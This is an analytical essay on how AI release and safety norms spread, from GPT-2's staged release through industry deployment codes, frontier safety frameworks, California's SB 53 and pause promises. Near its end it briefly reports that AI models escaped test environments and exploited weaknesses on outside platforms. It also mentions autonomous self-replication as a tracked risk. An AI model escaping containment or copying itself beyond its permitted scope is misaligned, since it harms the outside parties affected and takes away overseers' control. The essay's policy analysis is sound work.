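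OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as that letter, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement of the change with "Bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These details come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from a think tank opposed to the administration, but Altman's words leave little doubt that OpenAI limited the release because of the government's request.

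Analysts disagree about what kind of system this is. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as proof that the administration had little interest in regulation, which is a fair reading of its text. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order made approval compulsory in practice, which better describes what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

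Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. People familiar with it said it covers only closed models with leading hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The exemption is odd if the aim is to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because releasing open weights is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. Company executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

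### What descends from 2019

The case that later staged releases descend from GPT-2's is strongest at Anthropic, because some of the people are the same. Three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but kept it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023, when ChatGPT already led the market. Holding back a finished product while a competitor gained that lead is good evidence that the norm persisted, though a promise to stop development altogether would be stronger. Project Glasswing also resembles the 2019 partner agreements more than the release of successively larger models.

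An older precedent than GPT-2 comes from security researchers, who have long reported flaws to software makers privately and allowed time for a patch before publishing. OpenAI borrowed from that tradition in 2019 when it called GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Glasswing's partners were mostly the owners of vulnerable software, and any developer with a model like Mythos would have had reason to warn them first. OpenAI has a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model, called Daybreak. Glasswing does draw on GPT-2's example, but Anthropic might well have done much the same without it.

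| Release | Who got the withheld model first | What the public got later | Who wanted the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Research partners | The full weights | OpenAI |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Approved developers | Paid access, never the weights | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Software makers and security firms | No general release planned | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Partners whose names the government had | General access | The US government |

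The staged release of GPT-5.6 did not come from the 2019 norm in any useful sense. OpenAI, which had popularised staged release, wanted an open launch and accepted a staged one under pressure, two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models. OpenAI may have thought its safeguards made a delay unnecessary, which would be consistent with its reasoning in 2019, but the delay was still the government's idea.

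It is less clear where the government got the idea. The order followed the Mythos announcement by eight weeks, and its "trusted partners" closely resemble Glasswing's. But the Commerce Department had already signed agreements to test frontier models before release, and Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had proposed a similar trial period. If officials did copy Anthropic, its practice reached OpenAI through the government, at a time when Anthropic was no longer a small firm.

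## The 2022 deployment code of Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs

A company that keeps a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can decide who uses it and for what. OpenAI, the Canadian startup Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all sold access to their language models this way, and on 2 June 2022 they published a joint deployment code for the whole industry. All three had far less money and computing power than Google. But "small" fits OpenAI less well than the other two, because it was much larger and better known, had Microsoft's backing, and was probably already the leading seller of access to language models.

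OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out seven practices under three headings:

- **Prohibit misuse.** Publish usage rules that forbid material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and specify which uses need extra scrutiny and which are off limits. Build systems to enforce the rules.
- **Mitigate unintentional harm.** Evaluate models and reduce harmful behaviour, for example by training them on human feedback. Document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code.
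- **Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders.** Build diverse teams and ask widely for input. Publish lessons about safety and misuse. Treat all workers in the supply chain with respect, for example by letting people who label data opt out of a task.

The three companies called the code preliminary and expected it to change significantly, but they do not seem to have published a revised version. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that the recommendations were rather abstract and that nobody could enforce them, even against companies that signed up.

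### What the supporters promised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models provided statements supporting the code, but none promised to follow it.

Google called the code "a thoughtful step taken by these AI providers", describing it as the work of other companies. It also affirmed the importance of analysing models and training data to reduce harm and bias, which is part of the code's second heading, but did not mention usage rules or data workers. Microsoft came closest to a commitment when it wrote that the industry must continue to collaborate and share best practices, but this commits a company only to more discussion.

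Anthropic, then a young startup with no public product, described the practices as an important step in reducing the harms of language models. John Bansemer of CSET called them an important contribution to a global conversation. Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford centre, commended the three companies but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write detailed norms. He added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

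Google and Microsoft also had business ties to the companies they praised. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google's cloud division supplied Cohere with computing power. Radical Ventures, a Cohere investor, reposted Cohere's announcement as *Cohere releases LLM best practices with OpenAI and AI21 Labs*. The repost lists Google Cloud Platform as the supporter, so the endorsement may have come from the division that had Cohere as a customer. Meta supplied no statement, and xAI did not yet exist.

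### Usage policies

All the leading developers now publish usage rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred kinds of disclosure. All thirteen, including AI21, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit. Cohere and Microsoft declined to take part, but they publish rules too. Cohere's *Usage Policy* singles out high-risk activities such as automated decisions about a person's job, housing or health care, much as the code recommended.

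The code probably did not cause this. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and quoted the code as a sign that norms were emerging. But it also notes that websites, cloud services and public libraries adopted such policies long before language models existed. Companies would want usage policies even without the code, because they let a seller cut off a troublesome customer and shift responsibility for harm from the seller to the user. They can also hold back competitors. Of the 30 developers, 22 prohibited customers from training other models on their output or from building a competing service, neither of which the code mentioned.

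OpenAI had its own rules before the code, so at least in its case, the code described what the company was already doing. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tweet generators.

If large developers had copied the code, their policies should resemble those of the companies that wrote it. Klyman recorded which of 127 prohibited uses appeared in each developer's policy. Anthropic had endorsed the code, but its policy matched Cohere's on fewer than 60% of the 127 uses, and likewise AI21's. This is only weak evidence against copying, because Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses, more than any other developer, and a long list will differ from most others.

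A rule about automated posting is a better test because it is unusual and addresses spam and astroturfing, both concerns in the code. AI21 barred customers from automatically posting generated text where more than a hundred people might see it. Klyman found restrictions on automated posting at only four other developers: Cohere, Databricks and the research collaborations BigCode and BigScience. He found none at the dominant developers, including OpenAI, despite its early ban on tweet generators.

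The influence of law is easier to see. OpenAI's current policy prohibits social scoring, predicting crimes solely from a person's profile, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. These rules closely follow the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, including the exception. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models. In 2022, VentureBeat suggested that the code might be "soft compliance" ahead of the Act, which is plausible, though none of the three companies gave that as a reason.

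Later citations of the code come from research, including *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), the expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) and Klyman's study. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have cited it in their own later documents.

### Enforcing the rules

Publishing a rule is easy, but enforcing it requires staff and software and can drive away customers. Wan and colleagues gave companies up to five points for their usage policies, including one for explaining how they enforce the policy and one for publishing enforcement figures. Anthropic earned all five. Meta earned only the two points that every company got for stating who may use its models and for what, and none for enforcement. Meta's flagship model at the time had downloadable weights, which made its usage rules hard to enforce.

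Some models came with no usage policy. Klyman's examples include Microsoft's small Phi-2 and xAI's Grok-1, both released as downloadable weights. xAI had a written policy for its hosted products by January 2025 at the latest, about a year before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. The current version, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, explicitly forbids undressing real people. xAI had therefore published rules, as the code recommends, long before it had working controls.

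The code gave approval of customers' applications before launch as an example of enforcement, but OpenAI abandoned this control within five months. On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It planned to look for violations with a mix of automated and manual monitoring instead.

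This did not breach the code, which said only that enforcement "may include" approval, and monitoring may catch abuse that a pre-launch review would miss. But it is a poor sign for the norm's persistence that a company dropped a control that slowed customers down so soon after jointly recommending it. Approval has since returned for a few uses. By October 2025, OpenAI required it for national security and intelligence work. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), approval is now also required for law enforcement and for intermediaries that give others access to its models.

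### Evaluations, weaknesses and lessons

The code recommended training on human feedback to reduce unsafe behaviour, and this practice became normal. Klyman cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as developers that trained their models to refuse the kinds of requests their usage policies prohibit. The technique also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to use it too.

Companies report what is wrong with their models much less often. In the 2025 index, twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results may help people who want to sue. Liability could thus explain why companies publish usage policies, which protect them,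 more often than lists of known weaknesses, which can be used against them in court.

The table gives the index's results for two of the three companies that wrote the code and for three dominant developers. The results cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so some practices may have changed since.

| Company | Usage policy, points out of 5 | Risk results published at release | Monitoring after release, points out of 7 | Acquisition of training data, points out of 12 |
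|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 4 | Yes | 5 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 3 | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | No | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | No | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 3 | No | 0 | 0 |

Cohere, the remaining author, publishes test results for toxicity and bias in its model documentation, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). But it declined to take part in a transparency index, which is somewhat inconsistent with its earlier call for other companies to publish their lessons. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined.

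Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs do better than Google, Meta and xAI on risk results, but the code is probably not the reason. In 2023, the year after it helped write the code, AI21 scored 25 out of 100 in the index, well below the average of 37. By 2025 it had reached 66. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling mainly to businesses score high because their customers want assurances about data and risks. OpenAI, which has many consumers among its users, fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions. The researchers replaced more than half of the index's questions in 2025, so these comparisons are rough.

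VentureBeat noted in 2022 that Google already had a format for documenting a model's weaknesses, the model card, and had just used one for its PaLM language model. Documenting weaknesses was therefore not a new idea from small firms.

Publishing lessons about misuse, as the code recommends, is more common than it might seem from the table. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all published reports on how criminals or state-backed hackers tried to use their models. Such reports also advertise a company's vigilance, and security companies were publishing similar ones long before 2022.

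It is harder to judge whether companies built diverse teams and sought broad input, because the code set no measure of either. VentureBeat wrote that the recommendations on stakeholders might be the hardest to follow, citing Google's dismissal of the former heads of its AI ethics team as an example.

### Data workers

The code's recommendation on labour was unusually specific. It asked companies to set high standards for the working conditions of people who review model output in-house, and to hold outside contractors to "well-specified standards". Seven months later, the public learned how one of OpenAI's contractors had treated its workers.

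*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, revealed that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, to help make ChatGPT less toxic. From November 2021, Sama's employees in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. The lowest-paid workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 (the findings are summarised in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers*, 2023). Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, far more than these workers received.

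Four workers told TIME that the work had left them mentally scarred. Three said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama put the number at 70. Sama also said it paid more than double the minimum wage and offered counselling, which the workers said was hard to get because of the pressure to be productive. OpenAI said that classifying harmful material was necessary to keep it out of training data and to build tools that detect it.

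Sama's work for OpenAI could not have breached the code, because Sama ended the contract in February 2022, about four months before OpenAI and its partners published their recommendations. OpenAI may have had Sama in mind when it endorsed letting labellers opt out of tasks. If so, it did not publish what it had learned, although the code recommended publishing lessons about safety.

Since then, companies have disclosed little about the people who label their data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque. The 2025 index included twelve points for disclosures about acquiring training data, including where data workers were, how much they earned and what protections they had. OpenAI earned one of the twelve and xAI none. AI21 earned eleven, but this may reveal little about its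 treatment of workers, since several companies had answered the 2024 index's questions on data labour by stating that they used no such labour.

A company could treat its data workers well and publish nothing about it, so low scores do not prove that conditions are bad. But neither OpenAI nor the large developers have given outsiders a way to check. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's labellers in Kenya still comes from the workers who spoke to TIME.

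## Written frameworks for catastrophic risk

The 2022 code dealt mostly with everyday abuse of language models, such as spam and fraud. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and applying safeguards against rarer and far worse harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, when it was still small compared with Google, and took the idea from an even smaller non-profit. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have since published their own.

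### Biological weapons and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then certain safeguards must be in place. It groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. The decision involved three steps:

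1. Anthropic had set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
2. Anthropic tested its models for this ability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, included trials of how much the model helped novices, attempts to make it automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions.
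3. Anthropic compared the results with the threshold. Its policy required the stricter safeguards if a model had crossed the line, and also if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

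Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-government attackers. Anthropic added classifiers, which are programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time. More powerful classifiers scan afterwards for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around the safeguards. Some users are exempt from these blocks.

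Testing is the hardest part of the process. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

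Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 that it might not have needed, which is good evidence that the company acts on its written framework. This is weaker evidence that it would keep doing so if the safeguards were expensive, because Anthropic later said their cost had been reasonable.

### ARC Evals and the three leading developers

The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit. The team later became independent under the name METR. On 26 September 2023 it described what it called a responsible scaling policy. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team lists five things that such a policy should specify:

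- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to go on building more capable models;
- the protections needed to contain catastrophic risks;
- the procedure for catching early warning signs;
- the response if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready, including a pause;
- a way for outsiders to check that the developer does what it promised.

METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. The proposal was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue elsewhere. Some readers worried that the post would seem to present such policies as a good substitute for regulation, and a month later METR added that it did not intend them as one.

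Anthropic had published its policy a week before ARC Evals' post, and thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the wider framework that had inspired its own. Because ARC Evals was a much smaller organisation, this acknowledgement is strong evidence that it influenced Anthropic. Anthropic also hoped other leading developers would adopt the approach and start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems.

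OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and the board would be informed.

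OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to ARC Evals' post. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, announced in October 2023, also lists "autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)" as a risk. This was ARC Evals' own term for a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, and OpenAI very probably took it from them. However, ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023, so OpenAI could have learned the term without reading Anthropic's policy.

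Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained that the company would define "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, then run "early warning evaluations" often enough to detect when a model was approaching one. They wrote that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". The British government had used that exact term, but ARC Evals and Anthropic had not.

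### The British request and the other pressures of 2023

In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that its policy had encouraged other companies to do the same, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The timing is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but generous for Google DeepMind, which took eight. Other events in the same period may also have influenced the two companies.

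| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies promise the White House that they will test for dangers such as self-replication |
| September 2023 | The British government asks companies for their safety policies; Anthropic and ARC Evals publish |
| Late October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is preparing a framework; seven companies answer the British request |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit |
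| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |

The British request covered nine subjects. The top item in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is responsible capability scaling. The government wanted companies to decide in advance which risks they would monitor and, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, at what level of danger they would slow down or pause. This closely resembles ARC Evals' proposal.

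The government probably got the idea, directly or indirectly, from ARC Evals. ARC Evals had been consulting several parties about it, and its post of 26 September already cited a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. If so, the small non-profit influenced Google partly through the government. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still cites the British paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote as part of the conversation that informed its approach.

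OpenAI's motives are harder to separate. In October it presented its plans as a contribution to the British summit and a continuation of its promises to the White House. But it published the framework six weeks after the summit, when the government's deadline had passed, which suggests that it also had other reasons. OpenAI had announced the framework before its leadership crisis in November, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and soon took him back, so the crisis cannot have prompted it.

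The British request alone did not persuade most companies to publish a framework of this kind. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all answered the request, but none of them published one until 2025. Anthropic's example did not persuade them for more than a year either.

### The Seoul commitments and the twelve frameworks

Britain and South Korea then asked for more definite commitments. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to state which risks they would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those limits. They were to set the limits by the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

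The history *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) traces the commitments back to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the time, OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like her company's framework. So the governments asked the rest of the industry to adopt a practice that three developers already had.

The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish frameworks. METR's August 2024 comparison covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the summit in France, METR counted twelve. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) confirms that companies announced more than half of them in 2025. A government deadline explains this timing much better than Anthropic's example, which had been available since 2023.

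In December 2025 METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements: capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a procedure for updates. The table adds up METR's findings for each company. Company sizes are from when each company first published its framework.

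| Company | First framework | Size at the time | Elements out of 9, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Startup, small beside Google | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Market leader in chatbots, backed by Microsoft | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Part of a dominant developer | 9 |
| Magic | 2024 | Small startup making coding models | 7 |
| Naver | 2024 | Large South Korean internet company, far smaller than Google | 5 |
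| Meta | Early 2025 | Dominant developer | 9 |
| Microsoft | Early 2025 | Dominant developer | 9 |
| Amazon | Early 2025 | Dominant developer | 8 |
| xAI | Early 2025 | Young company with very large computing resources | 6 |
| G42 | Early 2025 | Large Emirati technology group, not a leading developer | 9 |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Dominant chipmaker, but not a leading developer of models | 5 |
| Cohere | Early 2025 | Startup, far smaller than the leaders | 4 |

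Eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight.

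By the end of 2025, the largest developers were following the rule more reliably than the small ones. Small companies may reasonably feel less need for it, since their models are usually less capable. The British government had also said that responsible capability scaling was not designed for models below the frontier.

Cohere's low total also reflects a disagreement about which risks matter. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes. At Seoul, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had urged companies to focus on the risks "most likely to create problems".

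METR counted twelve voluntary frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December, so the voluntary norm seems to have stopped spreading soon after the deadline. Since January 2026, outsiders have learned less from such a count, because California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework.

### What companies copied and what they weakened

Some of the later frameworks borrow heavily from the early ones. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023. OpenAI rated a model medium for weapons if it "increases ability for existing experts" to create a known threat. Microsoft does so if the model helps by "increasing the ability of an existing expert" to develop one. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and partner, and the shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

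Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. G42 is concerned about a person with only introductory biology experience, and OpenAI's 2023 example was someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. Magic's list of dangers includes autonomous replication and adaptation, which is ARC Evals' term.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have borrowed from each other. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in its first policy by comparing a model with search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI used the same comparison three months later. Anthropic's 2025 threshold refers to people with a basic technical background, which is closer to OpenAI's 2023 wording than to anything in Anthropic's first announcement. The companies seem to have taken the general structure of their frameworks from ARC Evals and Anthropic, but much of the detail from one another.

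Other companies changed the structure in ways that suited them. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold if other tools would help an attacker just as much. This definition is convenient for a company that has released many of its models' weights, but it is also sensible, because withholding a model does little good if an equivalent one is already available.

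xAI wrote only that its framework outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR counts this as having thresholds, which shows the limits of counting elements.

Google DeepMind's first version was also weaker than its predecessors because it required a mitigation plan to consider the overall balance of benefits and risks, which gave the company a good deal of discretion. In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety policies closely, published a post titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. According to a summary below the post, the framework was a step in the right direction but had fewer firm commitments than other companies' plans.

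The 2026 version also lets Google DeepMind consider its competitors when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company may conclude that releasing a model adds little danger "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations". It may also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. A competitor with weak safeguards can therefore lower the standard Google sets for itself.

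ARC Evals had foreseen this problem and proposed a stricter exception. A cautious developer could continue if others were racing ahead dangerously, but only after it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk include no such requirement. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its promise to stop.

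*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found most of them poor. A company that combined every leading practice already in use would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The commitments were often so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Companies may not follow even the clearer parts. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the protection of model weights, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that, of their earlier voluntary promises, companies had kept the one on securing weights least well.

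### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

California was the first American state to write the norm into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A "large frontier developer" must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assesses whether a model has those capabilities.

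The main change under California's AI safety law is that companies must follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment, at least under laws written for AI. But companies still choose their own thresholds, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, expanded it in July 2025 on the advice of experts convened by the governor, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

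*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends the approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. The paper presents this as a way for governments to learn about the risks before they write stricter rules, not as the last law on the subject.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers in New York must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

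The EU reached a similar result through its AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models, which it published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, as it is for the separate 2026 code on marking AI-made content. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose models have passed all its levels must therefore define a new one.

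Anthropic attributes all these laws, except the one in Illinois, partly to the principles behind voluntary policies like its own. The laws' resemblance to those policies supports that claim. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a type of document that hardly existed before September 2023, and its reference to thresholds for dangerous capabilities is recognisably ARC Evals' idea. The laws also changed the norm, as OpenAI's documents show.

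### Separate documents for the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies the relevant parts of the earlier one to California and EU requirements.

The two documents do not cover the same risks. When OpenAI revised its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The law brought the subject back a year later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU code requires companies to assess. OpenAI seemed reluctant to cover it, calling its approach exploratory and saying that monitoring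 after release might deal with such risks better than testing beforehand.

The law also set a lower threshold for catastrophe. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The 2026 document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are California's figures.

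OpenAI designated the new document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's SB 53. The legal duty to comply therefore seems to apply to the new document, and OpenAI can probably revise its older, more ambitious promises without breaking the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separating the documents is reasonable because engineers and regulators need different things from them, but it also lets companies keep promises out of the compliance framework if they don't want a court to enforce them.

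Nearly three years after ARC Evals' post, OpenAI, a dominant developer, still credited the non-profit with the idea. The company wrote in its compliance document that its approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR", though it had no legal reason to mention the source.

Both OpenAI and the state now want more than SB 53 requires. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to expand the law's safeguards. A company that already bears the cost of a framework has a commercial reason to want its competitors held to the same rules.

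In November, after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, Newsom released recommendations that go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. It also proposes that the state be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. ARC Evals had expected something like this in 2023, when it wrote that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

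## The promise to pause

A developer can easily publish a frontier safety framework, but keeping a promise to stop training or withhold a model when the safeguards are not good enough may put it months behind competitors that carry on. Anthropic made this promise in 2023, when it was a small company, and withdrew it in February 2026, when it was a large one. Six months later OpenAI, which had adopted a similar rule, stopped some of its training.

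### The 2018 charter and the 2023 open letter

OpenAI had stated a related rule in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research lab. It wrote in its charter that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, might become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

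OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause, and no other dominant developer is known to have copied it. The clause would be hard to apply because OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. It also might not slow AI down, since OpenAI would be lending its staff to the leader.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. It wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

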